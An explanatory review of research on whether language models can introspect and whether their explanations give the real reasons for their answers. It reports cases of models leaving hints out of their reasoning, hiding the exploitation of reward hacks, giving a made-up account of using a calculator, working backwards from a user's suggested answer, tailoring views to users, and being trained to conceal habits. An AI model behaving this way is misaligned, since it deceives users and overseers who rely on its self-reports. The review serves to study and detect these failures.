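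Ashuach and colleagues suspected that models might have private knowledge of whether they will answer correctly, but that it is hard to detect. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own internal states or those of another model that had read the same question. In most cases, the other model's states worked just as well. But the models in their study were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so internal states that predict whether one model will be correct will usually predict it for the other too.

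The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes that used a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5%, and this held for all three main models and all three sets of factual questions. On math, these probes still had no advantage.

This comparison arguably handicaps the observer, because its sense of whether it knows the answer is misleading on every question in the smaller set. That might account for some of the gap, but only if the observer has a private signal about its own knowledge, which the experiment was meant to detect.

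The difference between facts and math is also what one would expect if the signal comes from memory. Whether a model knows who won a minor prize in 2010 depends on what that model retained from its training, which is hard to judge from the question alone. Any competent reader can more easily see how difficult a math problem is. The advantage on factual questions appeared in the early-to-middle layers of the network and grew in later ones, which supports this explanation.

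Comparing two answers to the same question is another way to control for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. Before a model had stated an answer, a probe on its internal states could predict with some success whether it would be right. Across different questions, though, simple features of the question predicted this about as well. When the model answered the same question twice, its internal states still helped to identify the better attempt. The question was the same for both attempts, so its features could not distinguish them, although the text of the partly written answers might.

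The best evidence of privileged access therefore concerns facts that some models have memorized and others haven't. But in that experiment, the researchers' probes detected the signal, and the models never had to report it.

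## Can language models detect their own internal states?

Researchers can't find out whether a model detects its internal states just by asking it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was most likely imitating the way human writers often describe their work.

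### When does a self-report count as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The account of the poem fails this test. Their example of a report that passes is about sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a low temperature a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and at a high one it often picks unlikely words.

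They asked an older Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and use it to judge whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer, so the answer depended on the temperature in the way their definition requires.

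In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone who read the sentence could have reached the same conclusion. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her fever helped cause it, but she hasn't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model could still qualify if an outsider could match its reliability only by running a more computationally intensive analysis of its activations.

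They also repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google, sometimes asking for a "factual" sentence and sometimes for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high temperature after a crazy one, whatever the real setting was. A model judging another's temperature from the same sentence did as well as the model that had written the sentence.

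This last comparison is weaker than it sounds because neither model did better than guessing. The reports weren't reliably accurate, so they also fail Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The thermometer example is a better argument for the stricter definition than the experiment is.

But the woman with the thermometer is honest when she says she has a fever. Song and colleagues want privileged access for a practical reason. A model with such access could tell people things they couldn't find out as easily by testing it. A model without it could still report its states honestly if it had good evidence about them, just as the referee can report her confidence based on a colleague's observations.

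In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's report on its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends on that state, and does not rely on the model's own earlier output to do so. The model must also register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates the part of a network that makes it say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. Its answer is accurate and depends on the state it describes, but the model said the word without first registering the state as its own.

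### Predicting one's own behavior

A model might show privileged access by predicting its own behavior better than anyone else can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same responses from examples of the first models' behavior. Each model predicted its own responses better than the other model did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and appeared only on short tasks.

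Singh and colleagues point out that a model could predict its response by simulating the computation that would produce it, which could explain this result without any inward observation. Similarly, a person asked what she would order at a restaurant can look at the menu and choose. Her prediction will probably be right, and it may be better than that of a friend who has watched her order fifty times, but she makes it by thinking about the food, not by observing her own mind.

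In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found that models had no special advantage in predicting themselves. Models predicted other models better the more similar those models were to them, and a model's similarity to itself was enough to explain how well it predicted itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that the two results can be reconciled if a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, which helps it predict itself, but can use those concepts without being aware of its own processing.

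*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found a self-advantage without giving models special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, contains four tasks. In one, a model has to predict immediately a particular word in its reply to a prompt, such as the fifth. In another, it gives clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model has to guess. Across all the tasks, models tended to do better when the behavior was their own than when it was another model's (p = 0.021, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage).

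The researchers chose tasks on which different models give very different answers, so a model couldn't do well just by knowing what language models usually say. But they didn't check whether similarity between models explains the advantage, as it did in Song, Hu and Mahowald's study. The clue-giving task was also too easy to reveal much, since nearly every model scored above 90%.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests that such self-knowledge could come from ordinary training on what to say. Naphade and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with particular words. Afterwards it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" about those prompts, although the training had not included that question.

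### Injecting a "thought"

Self-prediction tests concern what a model will do and don't observe the internal states behind its behavior. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey devised a more direct test. He put a known concept into a model's internal state and asked whether the model noticed. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares this test to neurosurgery.

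To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words, which left a list of numbers that represented bread in particular. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added the bread pattern to its activations at one layer.

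An answer counted as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. This ruled out cases in which the model first wrote about a concept, such as bread, and then inferred from its own words that the concept had been injected. In one success, Lindsey injected a pattern he had extracted from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

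Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models generally did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released versions of Claude claimed to detect one. This matters as much as the 20% success rate, because a model that often claimed to detect an injection would sometimes be right by luck.

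Lindsey checked several less interesting explanations. An injection might simply make the model more inclined to say "yes", but it didn't do so when he asked unrelated questions whose answer was clearly "no". Or the model might claim to detect a thought only as a way to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. To test this, he told it to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. It did much worse when he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 answers then suggested that it had noticed the injection.

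Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from *before* the forced answer, it became more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect. So the model seems to check its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered, for what it had been about to say.

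Lindsey stresses that models usually fail to introspect, that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialized, and that nobody injects concepts into models in normal use. He could verify only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. The model also described the injected thought about shouting as overly intense, but it may have made that up. A user reading the answer could not tell which parts depended on the model's internal state.

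### Noticing without knowing what

Outside researchers can't alter the activations of Claude models, but they have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Their results suggest that noticing an injection and identifying what was injected are different abilities.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. Qwen3-235B reported up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B reported up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", and the others tended to be pleasant, concrete things, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

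The wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into an answer, while the correct ones came after about 43 words when the injection was at certain layers. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially for injections at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual. If the injection continues, it pushes the model toward talking about the concept until the model eventually produces the right word.

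They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own reactions, but the resemblance is only partial. A shopper who says she chose stockings for their knit has named a reason that could have affected her choice, whereas "apple" isn't a plausible explanation.

The detection rates also somewhat overstate Qwen's ability to detect injections. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" just as often when the researchers asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the layers where it distinguished itself from other models, a strong injection made it claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" even more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it does seem to detect some injections.

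In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The injections made the model more likely to say that it had detected one, but they made it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions by almost exactly as much, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Its yes answers were therefore no evidence that it had detected an injection.

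The researchers then gave the model a task in which a tendency to say "yes" couldn't help. They showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into its processing of one of them, and asked which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This worked only for injections into the first few layers, where an injection is perhaps not very different from changing the words themselves.

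### Trained to say no

A model may also detect more than its answer shows. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model whether it had detected one. They had also fixed the wording of the opening exchange in advance, so the only evidence of the injection available to the model was in the stored results of its earlier processing.

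With a plain prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could use information from its earlier states and summarizing Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Other results count against the idea that the document taught the model how to introspect. When the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model did better with meaningless filler text (84% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%) than with the document. It also reached 84% with the document and a false description of what the researchers had done. The document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

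A better explanation is that the model contains the information, but it tends not to appear in the model's output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities to see what the model would have output had it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" was close to 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. Some components in the later layers promote "no" by default. Components just after the point of injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the ones that promote "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

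This arrangement comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gained the ability when developers trained it to prefer the better of two answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate good answers. The subject of the paired answers hardly mattered, so the model probably didn't learn the skill from examples of introspection.

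Training also seems to suppress this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse some requests, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, although its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse requests.

If so, a model's "I don't detect anything" may be a poor guide to what it could report. It would resemble the bot Fred's "I'm not sure", except that Fred was following an instruction, while Gemma only has a trained habit. The man who repressed his unhappy childhood may be a closer comparison, since he also denies, when asked, something in his mind that influences him. As in his case, the false denial doesn't show that the model is trying to mislead anyone. But it does give a developer who wants honest self-reports reason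 to be wary of training a model to deny having any internal states.

### Is it more than noticing something odd?

Singh and colleagues accept that an injection gives the model private information, since nobody could detect it from the text alone. But they point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have scored just as well.

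They therefore added a condition in which they altered nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's results, with few false alarms in ordinary control trials. In the new condition, both often reported an injected thought although nothing had been injected.

The question may have caused this, because it had no option for an odd prompt. So Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no alteration. Llama did little better than guessing and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no alteration. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's results, also failed.

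The models may still have detected something about themselves. A person who suddenly feels dizzy knows something about her own state even if she can't tell whether she is ill or has been drugged. But she would be wrong to announce that someone had drugged her. Likewise, "something seems unusual" may be a well-grounded report from Llama, while "I detect an injected thought" claims more than Llama can detect. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, so it isn't clear whether Opus 4.1 would have made the same mistake.

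They also reexamined experiments in which models appeared to read their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had measured a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday actions, and labeled each sentence according to the result. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. But the labels often followed the meaning of the sentences. If the activations depend on whether an action is wrong, a model can predict the label for "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" by judging the action, without reading its activations.

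Singh and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. First, they found that a simple classifier using only the words, and none of the model's later processing, predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. Second, they created labels that still depended on the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy on these labels fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

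Aoki and colleagues found a similar problem with claims that models can *control* their activations. They made four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations. Because the sentence never changed, the models couldn't raise the score by changing what they wrote. Any effects were small and inconsistent. But honesty doesn't require this kind of control, since a person can honestly report a headache she can't get rid of.

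Singh and colleagues require second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model must represent something about its own states as well as use them. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some threshold. Its reports might be very accurate, but it would monitor itself only in the way a smoke alarm monitors a room. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma is more complicated than a single threshold, but it isn't obvious that it represents Gemma's states as Gemma's. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that their experiments don't establish this either.

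Requiring second-order computation, in which a model represents its own states, may be too strict for honesty, for models as for small children. If a model's reports reliably depend on its states, a listener can learn about those states from the reports, whether or not the model also represents them. Second-order computation matters more to the claim that a model has looked inside itself, which Singh and colleagues dispute.

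It is also unclear how much injected thoughts reveal about natural ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of a connection. The components that helped a model report an artificial disturbance overlapped moderately with those that helped it report signals from its ordinary processing. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without special training.

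### Self-knowledge without an inner monitor

Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states, much like the inner sense that Armstrong attributed to people. They explicitly exclude two other kinds of self-knowledge from their criticism, the inferential kind that Carruthers describes and the transparent kind that Byrne describes. A model might still know a good deal about itself in these other ways even if every claim about injected thoughts were mistaken.

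A language model could infer its internal states from evidence. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could privately answer a question several times, compare the answers, and, if they disagree, report that it is unsure. Another program could do the same, so this wouldn't be introspection by Song and colleagues' definition. But the report would still be accurate because of how the model actually behaves.

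A model could also use transparency. If a user asks whether it believes that ethanol boils at 78°C, it can answer by considering ethanol's boiling point. Concept injection can't test this ability, because an injected pattern for "bread" isn't a belief about bread, and the model couldn't find out whether the pattern was there by considering facts about the world.

In one Introspect-Bench task, Naphade and colleagues gave models difficult ethical dilemmas and asked them to predict, without writing out any reasoning, what they would decide after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its eventual decisions much more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has access to its own future behavior.

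Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, suggests something more like Evans's procedure. The model spread its attention more widely over the text when they asked it to predict its decision than when they asked for an immediate answer. They conjecture that this led it to consider the dilemma more carefully and broadly, which would mean that it predicted its decision by thinking harder about the dilemma.

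Transparency works only if the state that answers the question about the world also guides what the model does. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) shows that this condition can fail. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. For example, it might choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa based on how much he cares about noise and price. The training data never stated these preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each character cared about each feature.

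Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, the first correlation rose slightly to 0.92 and the second rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A model asked about Gregor Samsa's tastes can answer by thinking about him, and this seems to have worked in the later model. The earlier model could do the same, but its answers apparently drew on something other than what governed its choices.

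Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. In the more accurate models, choosing and reporting relied on much more similar parts of the network. They also took a smaller model that had never learned to report its preferences accurately and trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. This made its reports markedly more accurate. The researchers suspect that to report a preference accurately, a model has to store it early enough in the network for the parts that put information into words to use it.

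## Do language models give the real reasons for their answers?

A model that describes its preferences accurately can still be wrong about why it gave a particular answer. Suppose it recommends rejecting a paper and, like the referee, cites the small sample. It might have recommended rejection even with a larger sample.

Researchers can check by changing something that may have influenced the model, then seeing whether its answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the influence. Nisbett and Wilson tested people in much the same way, but the test works better on models because researchers can start a model afresh and compare its own answers with and without the suspected influence. A shopper choosing between the same stockings twice would remember the first time, so experimenters have to compare groups of shoppers.

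### Planting a hint

In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues were the first to use biased prompts to show that models don't always give the real reasons for their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the biases included a pattern in the positions of the correct answers and an answer attributed to an authority. These biases affected the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

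In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long reasoning trace before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When Chen and colleagues studied training that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models came to use the hints more but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

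The type of influence affects what a model would need to know about itself. A professor's opinion is some evidence for an answer, so a model that explained its choice by considering what supports the answer, as in Keeling's transparency method, could find that opinion and mention it. An answer's position on the page is hardly a reason to believe it, so the same method would miss the influence of position, just as it would for shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right.

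### Have newer models improved?

In early 2026, Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked its trace. The five kinds of hint given in words produced 10,276 switches.

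In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows that how often the models acknowledged these hints depends on how the traces are scored. A lenient method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and had three language models vote on the remaining traces. A stricter method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. In the table, B is the wrong answer.

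| Hint | Lenient method | Stricter method |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question lists B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone found B by breaking into the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

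The methods' results differ most for the professor, where 883 traces passed only the lenient test and 2 passed only the stricter one. In most of the 883, the model presumably mentioned the professor but argued for B on other grounds. The choice of method can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models on the lenient test and seventh on the stricter one.

Neither test shows that a model knows what influenced it. Young checked the traces only when the model had switched answers, so a model that cited every hint as a reason would get a perfect score, even if most hints made no difference to it. People also cite things that made no difference to them, as when readers of the Updike scene said the messy crib had moved them.

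The hint may not have caused every switch, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer. When Young moved the target answer to position A without adding a written hint, models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. With the hint about an earlier conversation, they switched in only 650 runs, about 11%. If 3% of answers would have changed anyway, more than a quarter of those 650 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the models were right not to cite it.

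These rates are mostly higher than Chen's, but that isn't good evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's stricter test and 39% on Chen's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within Young's study are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, about 15 points more than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, 12 points more than the older QwQ-32B. Larger models did not generally score higher. The lowest score was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash.

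Later models still leave out influences on their answers, especially when they have to infer them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model had to give a view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and it also received information about the user's politics. The information was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when a model looks something up.

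Gema and colleagues looked at answers that sided with the user and counted how often the model's reasoning trace included a plan to tailor the answer to the user. For all 15 models, traces included such a plan less often when the model had to infer the user's views, and less often when the information came through a tool instead of the user's message. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

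These figures probably include some cases where the model took the user's side by coincidence. There were only two sides to take, and the models took the user's in 43% to 58% of the answers that took a stance, depending on the condition. A model that would have taken that side anyway had no decision to report. Still, the results suggest that a high score on hints in the user's message may not carry over to models that work with tools. All the models in both 2026 studies are open-weight, so the results don't show whether closed models such as Claude have improved since Chen's test.

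### In the trace but not in the answer

Models mention hints much more often in their traces than in the answers they give users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. The model mentioned the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. In Young's study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

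Young's prompt only told the models to select one answer, so their not mentioning the hint doesn't show that they were hiding it. A model that replies "B" has made no claim about why it chose B, and it hasn't refused to explain. To find out whether it would hide the hint, researchers would have to ask for its reasons.

An experiment by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also describes, gives a better reason for suspicion. They gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. One explanation is that the model comments on a hint when it detects a problem and otherwise uses it without mentioning it. Its trace would then be a poor guide to its reasons, but not because it was hiding misconduct, since it disclosed nearly all the harmful hints.

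A reasoning trace may also play little part in producing the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes into them, and the effect on the final answer varied considerably from task to task. If a model gives the same answer with half its trace removed, that half probably wasn't needed, even if the reasoning in it looked sensible.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

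Hint tests can reveal that a model left a reason out of its explanation, but they don't show how it reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers tried to find out by identifying meaningful patterns in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and tracing how these affected one another. They also suppressed or replaced some patterns to check whether the answer changed as expected.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

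When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. This is partly right, because one route did combine the last digits. But the researchers found no sign that Claude had carried the one, and its explanation left out the estimate.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to add without such guidance. Its explanation may therefore come from what it knows about arithmetic lessons rather than from how it added. That would resemble how people explain their choices in Nisbett and Wilson's theory, by citing plausible causes. Anthropic's researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so Claude may also have added in other ways.

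In a harder problem, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The researchers found no evidence of any calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. A reader of the trace would wrongly think that Claude had derived the answer from the cosine.

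### Can models learn to report their reasons?

Other experiments show that models can describe fairly accurately what drives their choices, especially after training. A correct report could come from live access to the process behind a particular answer, or from stored knowledge that the model acquired in training. A referee has live access if she notices, while reading a paper, that it annoys her. She has stored knowledge if she knows that she is generally hard on papers with small samples.

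In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the original fictional-character experiment, which Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had random weights, from −100 to 100, for five features such as size and ceiling height. They then compared the weights each model reported with the weights they inferred from its new choices.

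The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For versions that hadn't learned the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually want in a home. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports about half the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 and 0.86 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

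This second round of training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. That result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because if a model relies on common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, another model with the same common sense might describe the first model's preferences just as well. The researchers didn't test whether it could.

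Plunkett and colleagues did not establish that models have live access to their reasons. They asked models about preferences that applied to every choice a character made, and averaged ten reports for each character. They also point out that training a model to choose in a certain way might have taught it to describe those choices correctly without introspection.

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish an accurate report from a grounded one, which arises from the process it describes. They activated the parts of a model that mattered most for one task, choosing or reporting, and measured how much of its behavior on the other task this restored. Restoring a given share took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in models that reported accurately than in those that reported inaccurately. This fits the overlap they found between choosing and reporting, and suggests that both use the same stored preference.

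However, some of the accurate models showed little overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly but by an unrelated process. It would resemble the Lucky Spiritualist, whose psychic happened to be right about what he believed. Two of their smaller models learned to choose well but tended to report the opposite of the weights they were using.

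Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing whether a model knows why it gave a particular answer. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: A", and also recorded its answers without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. The hint changed the answer in about half the cases, so the copy couldn't succeed by always predicting a change.

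On new questions, the trained copy was completely right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the same training, was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that the hint would make a difference.

The copy can't have memorized these answers, since they vary from question to question. But it may not have had direct access to the original decision. It could have answered the question again to work out what its answer would be without the hint. The training had also changed the copy, so strictly speaking it was explaining the original model rather than itself.

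Its advantage over Llama may come from its similarity to the original, as Song, Hu and Mahowald argued about self-prediction. Li and colleagues found some support for this in another task, where models described what activation patterns from Llama-3.1-8B represented. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied stored knowledge more directly in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of versions of one model to have known habits, such as downplaying fire risks or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that made each version describe its own habit. The same adapter worked on models with habits that were not in its training.

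One test used 56 models that other researchers had given a hidden habit and trained not to admit it. With the adapter, 50 of them described the habit correctly at least some of the time. An AI investigator identified the habit in 59% of its attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter can also produce false confessions. In another test, models that weren't deliberately underperforming claimed to be doing that or something similar in 15.8% of their answers.

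These reports describe what a model tends to do, not why it gave a particular answer. For example, researchers trained one model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that it was trying to get higher scores, which was the reason for every habit. A referee might similarly know that she rejects papers from one laboratory without knowing that she resents its director.

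### Is a false explanation dishonest?

A model that knows what influenced its answer and hides it is being dishonest, at least in whatever sense a model can "know" things. If it doesn't know, its explanation is a mistake, like human confabulation. The explanation may also be meant only to justify the answer, not to describe how the model reached it.

Claude's account of its addition looks like a mistake, since nothing in the experiment suggests that it could have reported its two routes and chose not to. Still, it could have said that it "probably" carried the one. Its claim to have used a calculator is harder to excuse, because it could have found out that it had no calculator by checking its tools, without examining its activations. By King's definition this looks like bullshitting, since Claude presented itself as having done a calculation when it had only produced a number.

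If a student asks how to get 95, it is honest to explain carrying, just as it is honest for mathematicians to publish a tidy proof without the false starts that led to it. The explanation becomes false only if the speaker presents it as the way she found the answer. Reasoning traces are harder to judge, because it isn't clear that they are meant to inform anyone. If a trace is rough work, leaving out a hint is no more dishonest than leaving it out of one's notes. A developer who offers the trace to users as a record of the model's reasons is making a stronger claim about those reasons than the trace contains.

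Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking different questions. Suppose a model switches to B after reading that a professor favors B, and then defends B with a chemical argument. If they ask why B is correct, the model can honestly leave out the professor. They could then ask whether it would have chosen B without the professor's opinion. If it says no, its first explanation was probably just a justification of B. If it wrongly says yes, it either doesn't know about the influence or is concealing it.

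To find out whether a model is concealing the professor's influence or doesn't know about it, researchers could tell it in some conversations that relying on the professor is welcome and in others that it is forbidden. A model might admit the influence when it is welcome just to be agreeable, so the test would have to include questions on which the professor made no difference. If the model can tell which answers were influenced when reliance is welcome, but denies every influence when reliance is forbidden, it is probably concealing what it knows. If it can't tell in either condition, it probably doesn't know.

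Evidence from inside the model would help, but a trace of the professor's opinion in its activations wouldn't be enough, because the model might still be unable to report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight models couldn't report artificial changes to their activations better than chance, although a simple classifier could detect the changes in the two models where Ferrara tried it.

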